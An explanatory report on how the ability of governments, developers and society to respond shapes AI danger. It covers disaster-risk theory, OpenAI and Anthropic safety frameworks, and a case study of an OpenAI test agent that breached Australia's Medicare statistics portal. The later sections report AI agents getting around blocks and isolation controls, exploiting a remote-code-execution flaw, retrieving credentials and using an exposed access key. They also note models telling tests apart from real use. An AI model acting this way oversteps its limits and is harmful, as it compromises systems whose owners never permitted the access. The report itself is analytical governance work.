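# How the ability of governments, developers and society to respond affects which AI capabilities are dangerous

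## Why the same AI capability can be dangerous in one place and manageable in another

An AI capability is a kind of task that a model can carry out to some standard, such as writing a persuasive fraudulent email or finding a flaw in the software behind a bank's website. How much harm it does depends on both the model and where people use it. If an intruder uses a model to break into a bank whose staff notice within an hour and cut the connection, the bank suffers only a brief disruption. If nobody notices for a month, an intruder using the same model may have emptied thousands of accounts and covered the trail.

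Response capacity is the ability of governments, developers and society to detect an AI-enabled harm, attribute it, and stop or repair it in time. Much of AI governance relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards or forbids deployment. These thresholds treat danger as a property of the model. The rival view is that danger depends on both the capability and its surroundings. Each deployment environment (the country, sector or institution in which people use a model or feel its effects) would then have its own safe limit, the highest level of capability that a developer can deploy there without expected harm exceeding what people tolerate. The limit would differ between countries, and it would rise or fall as a country got better or worse at responding.

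### Hazard and vulnerability

Disaster researchers had already made this argument about earthquakes and floods. In *At Risk* (second edition, 2004), Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues object to the phrase "natural disaster". They argue that an extreme natural event becomes a disaster only when it reaches a vulnerable group of people, and that those people's unsafe living conditions have their own, often remote, causes. *Risk, Hazard and Vulnerability*, an introductory page, credits them with the pseudo-equation risk = vulnerability × hazard. If each factor is 0 for low and 1 for high, the product is 1 only when both are high, so a violent storm over empty ocean has a risk of 0.

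A hazard, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific synthesis by more than 100 experts, is any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm. A capability is therefore not itself a hazard. It makes certain hazards possible, or cheaper, or more frequent. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer from a given event; UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017), an entry in the official terminology of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, lists physical, social, economic and environmental ones. Hospitals that run on old, unpatched software are a vulnerability in this sense, and so is a country's dependence on a single payment network. (Security engineers use the same word for an individual flaw in a program. Here "software flaw" will do for that.)

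*Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, a reprint of the UN glossary, defines capacity as all the strengths and resources with which a society manages and reduces disaster risk, from infrastructure to leadership. Coping capacity is what people use to get through a shock and its immediate aftermath, and according to the glossary it requires awareness, resources and good management in normal times too. Adaptive capacity reduces a risk over the medium and long term through policies and other measures.

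On paper, ideas from disaster research can be applied to AI, since the scope of the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) includes man-made and technological hazards, sudden or slow. But AI misuse differs from natural disasters in two ways. Unlike a flood, a criminal may well look for the country with the weakest police, so hazard and vulnerability are not the independent factors that multiplying them suggests. Attribution, which means establishing which system, operator or person caused an event, also matters much more in the study of AI incidents than in the study of earthquakes.

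The ability to respond affects how dangerous an AI capability is through response time, the time from the start of a harmful event to its containment. This includes the time people take to notice that something is wrong (detection) and trace its source (attribution). It also includes the time before somebody with the power to do so revokes access, patches the software or restores the service (action). These stages often overlap, so their durations can't simply be added up. For example, a hospital can unplug an infected server before anybody knows who infected it. But unplugging the server protects only that hospital. Somebody still has to identify the attacker, or the AI agent (an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line), to stop it from moving on to the next hospital.

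### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), a philosophy paper, gives an early and extreme version of this idea. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. In his scenario, physics students work out the method, and a small fraction of people use the method out of hatred, greed or curiosity. In his optimistic version, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and watch everybody. In the pessimistic version, society breaks down until nobody is left who can assemble the device.

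Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He thinks the world is in that condition now, and he describes three features of it. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably intercept an individual or small group preparing something terrible. Global governance is also limited, so states cannot reliably solve coordination problems where vital security interests are at stake. And human motives are diverse enough that a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

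Bostrom treats a technology as dangerous relative to a given level of state capacity. In his account, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy means of destruction, and it may close when affordable protection arrives. Whether police could intercept the technology's users in time depends on how long it takes to deploy, how observable the preparations are, and whether anybody can tell them apart from innocent behaviour. He also describes a case where a slow response is harmless. When many people each do slight damage that accumulates over years, as with greenhouse gases, a state can penalise polluters afterwards and let a few slip through.

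Bostrom's argument about timing matters most for AI. He doubts that it would work to wait until a specific danger comes into view before building the capacity to deal with it, because a serious surveillance and response system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. International agreement is even slower. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused, but concedes that even a dormant system makes oppression more likely.

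Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, and he does not say whether the benefits of mass surveillance or stronger global governance would outweigh the costs, which include giving despots a better tool. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. But the argument does not need so high a threshold. It also applies to smaller harms, such as a ruined hospital system or a bad year for fraud, where the amount of damage depends on ordinary police forces and incident teams rather than a surveillance state.

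### Places to intervene

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) shows where those ordinary institutions can act by dividing the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and a wider impact follows. Limits on AI models act on the first two steps. Adaptation, as the paper calls it, acts on the last three and takes as given which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread.

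One example is spear phishing, fraudulent email written for a specific recipient. A criminal might automate it with a language model to steal a company's secrets.

- Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely. The company can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, and the state can make the threat of punishment credible.
- Defence accepts that the emails arrive and lowers the chance that they succeed, through staff training, automatic warnings, or a rule that only a few people may open sensitive files.
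- Remedy accepts that the criminal got in and limits what follows. The company might, for instance, have planted false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign buyer cannot trust the haul.

The proposed remedies for attacks on critical infrastructure resemble what emergency planners already do: backup power for hospitals, compensation schemes, and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

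Strengthening the ability of governments and society to respond matters because AI models are getting cheaper to build. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and a claim by the company Mosaic two years later that it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more developers reach a given capability, controlling all of them becomes harder and less desirable. If a model is open-weight, meaning its parameters are public and anyone can run it, its developer can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it, so any response must come from others.

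The framework is a way of generating options and does not endorse any particular intervention. A companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, gives road deaths as an encouraging precedent. They began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing and cars were not getting slower. Speed limits, safety campaigns and changed attitudes to drink-driving were part of the reason, but so were seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones, which are changes to the car. The example therefore shows that a technology can become less deadly as it spreads, but not how much of the improvement came from society's response.

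Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For cyberattacks, resisting means using measures such as multi-factor authentication. Absorbing means splitting a network into segments and shutting down the infected ones while backup systems keep running. Recovering means rebuilding from copies that were never online, and adapting means reporting incidents so that the next victim is better prepared. They argue that risk comes from a model's interactions with people, institutions and other technologies as well as from the model itself, which applies the disaster researchers' view to AI.

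There is little evidence of how well most measures against AI-related harm work, and what suits one country's languages and institutions may not suit another's. A country's response to an AI incident could also stall if an excellent technical team had to wait for a telephone company or a court. Similarly, after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because staff could not get to work over damaged roads and railways.

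### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how much response time might matter. They should not be read as estimates, because *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus even on what the state of the art in modelling AI risk is. The calculation follows a common approach in cybersecurity, where analysts split risk into how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much each costs.

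Suppose two countries face the same AI-assisted attackers. Each country suffers ten successful attacks a year, and each attack costs $5 million a day until it is contained. Both countries tolerate losses of up to $500 million a year. Country A contains an attack in 4 days, so it loses 10 × 4 × $5 million = $200 million a year, which is within its limit. Country B takes 40 days and loses $2 billion a year, four times its limit.

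Now suppose that each step up in model capability doubles the number of attacks. One step would raise Country A's losses from $200 million to $400 million, and it would take about 1.3 steps (log₂(2.5)) to reach its limit of $500 million. Country B is already losing $2 billion, so capability would have to fall by two steps to bring its losses down to $500 million, within its own limit. A model that is comfortably safe to deploy in A is therefore already too dangerous for B.

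In this version, halving the response time offsets exactly one step of capability, because it halves the loss per attack and so cancels one doubling in the number of attacks. Country B could bring its losses down to its limit, with the model unchanged, by cutting its response time from 40 days to 10. The stage that causes the delay also matters. If 30 of B's 40 days pass before anyone notices the attack, B would still lose $1.5 billion, three times what it tolerates, even if it then attributed the attack and acted instantly.

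A slow response matters less when an attack does the same amount of damage each day than when the damage grows as it spreads. Many harms spread, as malicious software does when each infected machine infects others. If the total damage from an attack starts at $1 million and doubles every 4 days, it reaches $2 million in Country A, which stops the attack after 4 days, and $1,024 million in Country B, which takes 40 days.

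| Invented example | Country A (4 days) | Country B (40 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant damage: loss per attack | $20 million | $200 million |
| Constant damage: loss per year | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Position against the $500 million limit | 1.3 steps below | 2 steps above |
| Doubling damage: loss per attack | $2 million | about $1 billion |
| Doubling damage: loss per year | $20 million | about $10 billion |
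| Position against the $500 million limit | 4.6 steps below | 4.4 steps above |

The gap between the countries has widened from about 3.3 steps to 9. B now gains a full step for every 4 days it cuts from its response. With constant damage, cutting the response from 40 days to 36 gained it about a seventh of a step.

The model lets damage keep doubling, but an attack eventually runs out of things to damage, so B's real curve would flatten somewhere. More seriously, the model assumes that capability changes only the number of attacks. Jackson and colleagues criticize simpler risk models for often treating their variables as independent, and this model does the same. A more capable AI might also write malicious software that spreads faster or takes longer to notice, which would lengthen the response time that the example holds fixed. Attackers might also prefer B because it responds slowly.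 Either effect would push B further over its limit. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries, in which perceived preparedness for cyberattacks against critical infrastructure varies widely by region, but the survey does not measure actual response times.

### Where a faster response changes nothing

The example depends on damage growing with time. If an attack instead did all of its $100 million of damage in the first second, countries A and B would both lose $1 billion a year, each would be one step above its limit, and B would gain nothing by responding as quickly as A. Most attacks would probably do some damage at once and more over time. If each attack did $30 million of damage at once and then $5 million a day, country A would lose exactly the $500 million a year that it tolerates, and it would still lose $300 million if it responded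 instantly.

Irreversible harm is a slightly different case. When a thief publishes a million medical records, catching the thief the next day may prevent a second theft, but it does not make the records private again. Bernardi and colleagues worry about paths that lead to permanent damage if they run unchecked even for a short time. In their example, which unfolds slowly, mass job losses end in social instability, which would be harder to reverse than the early stages of automation would have been to manage. Speed matters in such cases only until the damage becomes permanent, because a later response cannot undo it.

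Bostrom's typology includes an extreme case in which discovering a technology itself causes accidental devastation, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into another form of matter. Police and incident teams could do nothing about that. Between this and ordinary crime, he places a biological agent that a semi-skilled team of five could make in a year and that would kill billions if released once. By assumption, nothing done after the release can save the situation, so anyone trying to stop it would have to act during the year of preparation. Harms like these have to be addressed beforehand, through avoidance and defence, a longer adaptation buffer (the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, which defenders can use to prepare), or a limit on the capability itself.

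## How AI developers' safety frameworks count, or ignore, the outside response

Developers try to deal with such harms in advance through safety frameworks, which name the capabilities a company considers dangerous and the safeguards it will add when a model reaches them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of their commitments are voluntary. A company can define danger by what a model can do, by the harm the company expects in the world, or by the harm left over after banks, hospitals and police have responded. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly defined it by what the model can do. When they do consider the outside world in their frameworks, they more often consider what rival companies release than how well anyone can respond.

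### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
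- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools that existed without frontier AI (OpenAI gives 2021 as an example date).
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure can remedy it.

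The last criterion concerns response capacity, although OpenAI does not use that term. It selects harms for which a faster response would make little difference, and excludes any harm that builds up slowly and can be repaired, however large it grows.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, explaining that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It still bans the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates influence operations, but under other policies. OpenAI's criterion depends on whether a remedy is feasible, but OpenAI does not specify for whom. An election authority with a large staff and the trust of voters might correct a fake recording within hours, while a country without one might not correct it until after the vote, when it may be too late. The criterion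 therefore depends on an assumed typical level of response, which the framework does not measure.

### Thresholds based on what the model can do

OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold in each area it tracks, and describes both mainly in terms of what the model can do. For instance, a model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would give.

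The fixed date matters because small gains between models can add up to a meaningful one. Suppose that novices succeed at some dangerous task 1 per cent of the time with 2021 tools, that each new model adds 2 percentage points, and that a company counts a gain of 5 points as meaningful. The third model crosses that threshold, with a gain of 6 points, if the company compares it with 2021 tools, but no model does if the company compares each one with its predecessor.

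OpenAI's cyber thresholds have no such date. One way for a model to reach High is to automate whole attacks against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. What counts as hardened depends on what hospitals, banks and power companies have done to protect themselves. If they all improved their defences, a model could in principle fall back below the threshold without having changed. So even a threshold based on capability depends partly on outside defences, and OpenAI's evaluators have to decide what counts as hardened when they choose which systems to test against.

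OpenAI can still release a model that reaches High. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers whether the company's safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI's leaders make the decision. At Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI's rule was simpler until 2025, when the beta version of its framework allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation. Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety experts disagreed about the changes.

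In both versions, the mitigations are almost entirely OpenAI's own, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users and checking their identities. OpenAI lists channels to law enforcement as a possible safeguard, and for High cyber capability it promises to help improve cyberdefence. It also cites the scarcity of "societal safeguards" as a reason the Critical biological threshold is so serious. But it sets no condition that outside defences must meet before a release.

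OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets targets for the company's own response time. OpenAI monitors models during training and testing, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If both targets are met, about an hour passes between detection and containment. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it watches. The framework has no equivalent target for a bank or hospital that has to cope with a released model.

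### When a rival releases a similar model

OpenAI also allows itself to change its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

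The reasoning is that safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can switch to another. That holds only to the extent that they do switch, and the rival's model might be harder to use, more expensive or worse in their language. The rival's release also does nothing to help responders, who may already have more attacks than they can handle. That would be a reason to tighten safeguards on other models. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could cover this, but only if somebody checked how overloaded responders were.

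The requirement to stay stricter than the rival offers some protection against a race to the bottom. Two companies with this rule could not keep undercutting each other, but both could still lower their standards towards those of a third company without it.

### OpenAI's unfinished revision

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal cybersecurity test. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) presented this as a coming rewrite. In the announcement, OpenAI discusses monitoring, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and security, but not the framework's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion or its clause about rivals.

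Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its model Astra as its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. It used the existing framework and based the rating on what Astra could do with the right tools and access. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it seems not to have done so. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. No revised text appears to have come out by early December, so the criterion and the clause about rivals seem unchanged since 2025.

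### Anthropic's move away from a fixed commitment

Anthropic began with a stricter rule. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the first Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 matched levels of capability to required safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures.

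Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, saying it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even where the policy does not require it. By December it had used that freedom to delay the initial training of new models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that cites TechCrunch. Anthropic did not attribute the delay to any particular incident, according to the same report.

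Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, consists mainly of a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, and it provides for outside reviewers. The old safety levels now have only an appendix of notes. Another appendix sets out commitments related to competitors, but no heading concerns the ability of governments or society to respond. A Risk Report could still take that ability into account, because any estimate of overall risk has to assume something about who would notice an attack and how soon they would stop it. A reviewer could ask Anthropic to state that assumption.

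### California's definition by deaths and dollars

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines risk by the harm caused. To comply with it and with the European Union's code of practice for AI models, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, separately from its Preparedness Framework. Under the new document, the risks OpenAI has to manage include any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

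Response capacity therefore affects whether an incident meets this definition. In the earlier invented example of malicious software that spreads, the same attack would pass the $1 billion threshold in country B, which responds slowly, but stay far below it in country A, which responds quickly. Because the definition requires a "single incident", a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion without meeting it.

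In practice, response capacity enters these decisions less than the definition suggests. Jackson and colleagues note that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act largely leave open how to assess risk. OpenAI translates harm back into capability tiers, and its upper cyber tiers closely follow the High and Critical thresholds of its Preparedness Framework. It does consider the remaining risk, but in light of its own safeguards.

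The document also covers harmful manipulation, which includes much of the persuasion category that OpenAI had removed. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which amounts to relying on a quick response.

### Why a fixed threshold might be better

A developer can test a model before releasing it. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks it chose in advance, then brings in human experts when the results are unclear. It treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Despite these weaknesses, a developer can repeat a test and an outside evaluator with access can check it, but nobody can do the same for all the police forces, banks and hospitals in a country. A drill shows how one institution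 performed on one day, when its staff may have known it was coming.

Counting the outside response also creates bad incentives. If developers held back their models wherever the response was slow, a government could spend less on its incident teams and leave developers to bear part of the cost, though losing access to better models might encourage it to spend more. A developer would earn more by believing that outside defences are good.

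In the earlier example with constant daily damage, a company that assumed the outside response would take 10 days, when it actually took 40, would set the safe limit two steps of capability too high. If damage doubled every 4 days, the same mistake would set the limit 7.5 steps too high.

A company that relies on outside defences may also neglect its own. If a company wants no more than 10 per cent of attempted attacks to succeed and ignores outside defences, it has to stop 90 per cent itself. If it believes that banks and police stop 80 per cent of the attacks that get past it, it needs to stop only 50 per cent, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But if banks and police really stop only 40 per cent, then 6 per cent of attacks succeed under the first approach (0.1 × 0.6) and 30 per cent under the second (0.5 × 0.6), three times the company's limit. The real figure would probably be higher, because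 attackers who can get past a developer's monitoring are likely to be better than average at getting past a bank's.

Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of "red lines" for AI partly to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than as something to manage. The ban on chemical weapons makes no exception for countries that are better able to treat victims.

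### What a test of the model leaves out

A counterargument is that tests of the model alone predict harm poorly. Jackson and colleagues argue that risk modelling must go beyond measuring capabilities in isolation and trace how harm arises through people and institutions. Engineers can do this for a nuclear reactor because they can list most of the ways it might fail. A general-purpose AI system is used in too many settings for that, and what it can do depends on the tools people connect to it. OpenAI concedes part of the point in its framework, noting that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

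The Hugging Face incident supports this reply. OpenAI knew that it was testing dangerous cyber abilities, since that was the purpose of the exercise. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's monitoring did not then cover every training and testing run in which models used tools. Measuring the models' abilities more accurately would have done little to close that gap, and OpenAI responded mainly with stronger isolation and wider monitoring. In the same document, OpenAI urges governments to strengthen cyber defenders during a "defender's window", before dangerous abilities become widely available. OpenAI evidently thinks that outside defences affect the danger, even though its thresholds mostly leave them out.

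OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The limits could change as safety techniques improve and as humans become more capable.

One proposal is to measure AI using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). For example, a model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

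Perplexity is a poor choice for the testable number that the case for fixed thresholds requires. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' perplexity values are hard to compare and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Perplexity is also only distantly related to harm, since two copies of a model have the same perplexity even if one can only chat and the other can move money between bank accounts.

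### Where each argument holds

Fixed thresholds are easiest to justify for harms that are immediate or permanent. Outside responders could do little about these harms, so a developer loses little by leaving responders out of the calculation. OpenAI's criteria are a reasonable way to identify such harms.

Fixed thresholds are a poor guide to harms that are slower and easier to repair, such as most fraud and much ordinary cybercrime. They would either hold back a model that a prepared country could manage or, as with persuasion, leave the harm outside the framework. The objection that nobody can certify society's defences is also weaker for these harms than it first appears, because a developer could check something narrower, such as how many hospitals have installed a particular software update or how long banks took to notice the last ten intrusions.

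The incentive problem remains, and it is worse when a company overestimates outside defences. Underestimating them loses the company some sales, while overestimating them may expose other people to attacks they cannot stop. Developers could therefore tighten a limit fairly easily when there is evidence of a slow response, but should need independently checked measurements to loosen one.

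## An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June to November 2026

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It did little damage, but 88 days passed before officials took the site offline. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the BBC described the break-in as probably the first known breach of a government system by rogue AI agents. The response time can be measured almost to the hour from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026.

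Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator asked for them. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, used them to reconstruct a timeline of the events in Australian time.

### How the agent got in

OpenAI gives its models research questions during training and evaluation so that they get better at finding and interpreting public information. One question concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The experimental model given this question was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

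The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs this portal for researchers who need aggregate figures. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said the agent met repeated blocks and found a way around them.

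The agent had discovered that it could make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. This is called remote code execution, and it is one of the most serious kinds of software flaw because an intruder who can run commands on a server can often do anything the website's own software can do.

### Where the 88 days went

| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days | Who could have shortened it |
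|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI and Services Australia |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| Email to portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 | Services Australia |

Nobody in the Australian government seems to have known about the break-in for the first 83 days. Albanese's figure of 84 days runs from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

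OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, so the team may have found it slightly earlier, which would shorten the first stage and lengthen the second. The team found it only because OpenAI had begun searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring. Its target of raising an alert within 30 minutes would have helped in June only if its monitoring had detected the agent's behaviour.

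Services Australia could also have noticed the break-in. Its security operations centre works around the clock, and in September its staff were able to check OpenAI's account against the agency's logs. But no published record shows that Services Australia detected the intrusion itself. The AI agent's requests may have looked like ordinary traffic to a public website, or Services Australia may have had no alarm that they would trigger.

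OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, in an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Gallagher acknowledged that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. They missed the email on Thursday and opened it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, about 35 hours after it arrived. The cybersecurity team began checking the flaw after the weekend, on Monday, and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September with the help of penetration testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses.

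Executives then discussed the consequences of switching the portal off, and took it offline at 6 p.m., 34 minutes after telling the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber intelligence agency. The ASD first contacted OpenAI's Australian team the next day, so Services Australia had contained the problem without a briefing from OpenAI, using only the email and its own tests.

Others in the government heard later. The minister's advisers were told on 17 September, and the Prime Minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute on 19 September, nine days after the email. When a ministerial aide asked whether the agency had involved the institute, Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, replied that it had concentrated on verifying the flaw, limiting the damage and looking for further activity. These delays did not slow the response at the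 portal, which was already offline. They could have mattered if the agent had been moving between agencies, although the ASD, which can warn other agencies, had known since 15 September.

The public learned of the incident last, when Albanese disclosed it on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's email. On 18 September, staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and McDonald had planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

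Officials had already received warnings about the weaknesses involved. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that a 2024 audit found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to ten recommendations, according to the national audit office (ANAO). In 2026, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* warned government agencies that advanced AI increases the risk from old systems and known flaws. The portal was an old system, and after the breach Gallagher asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected site.

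### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving the affected agencies a detailed account, according to *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI incidents. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October.

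The explanation is worth taking seriously. OpenAI was searching a huge number of records and had found activity at several agencies, so a hasty notice might have named the wrong system or caused unnecessary alarm. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report, companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. The government might never have known if OpenAI had kept quiet. The email also described the flaw, named an affected page and offered a briefing with supporting evidence.

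A short warning in August that anyone could run commands through the reporting page would have let Services Australia test the page and switch it off without waiting for a full investigation. While OpenAI investigated, the flaw stayed open to anybody else who found it. OpenAI made the delay worse by writing to a public inbox when it had better contacts available. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, and Marles says Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it then.

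On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, with six incident reports that did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware suggests that this was by design, because OpenAI puts incidents affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track". Publicising an unrepaired flaw could attract criminals, but that does not justify delaying a private warning to the organisation that has to repair it. According to Albanese, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

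### Why officials rated the impact as low

The portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims and personal details. In its email, OpenAI reported that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. A briefing for the minister on 18 September called the incident "low impact" for much the same reasons.

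Ten days after that briefing, OpenAI published an account that differed on one point. It listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Credentials are passwords, keys or similar secrets that may open other systems. Nothing published suggests that anyone misused them or that they gave access to patient records, so the low rating may still be right. But officials had relied partly on an assurance that the company responsible later had to correct, and they were still checking the logs themselves when they briefed the minister.

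On 24 September, Marles described the agents' interactions with three other government websites as "entirely normal" and limited to public information. But according to OpenAI's later account, the agents tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, though the material they downloaded there seems to have been public. A crime statistics system in New South Wales returned internal settings and job logs. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. OpenAI has since given notice of a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

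In November, Albanese still called the direct implications minor, but warned that similar behaviour elsewhere could be more serious. That seems fair. The rating is based on what this agent took from this portal, so it is weak evidence of how well Australia would cope with an intruder who meant harm.

### The same delays with a harmful intruder

If a criminal had used the same flaw and caused $5 million of damage a day, as in the invented example of countries A and B, the loss over 88 days would have been $440 million. About $270 million would have accumulated before OpenAI recorded the break-in, $145 million while it investigated, and $25 million after it sent the email. A country that tolerates losses of $500 million a year could absorb one such attack but not two.

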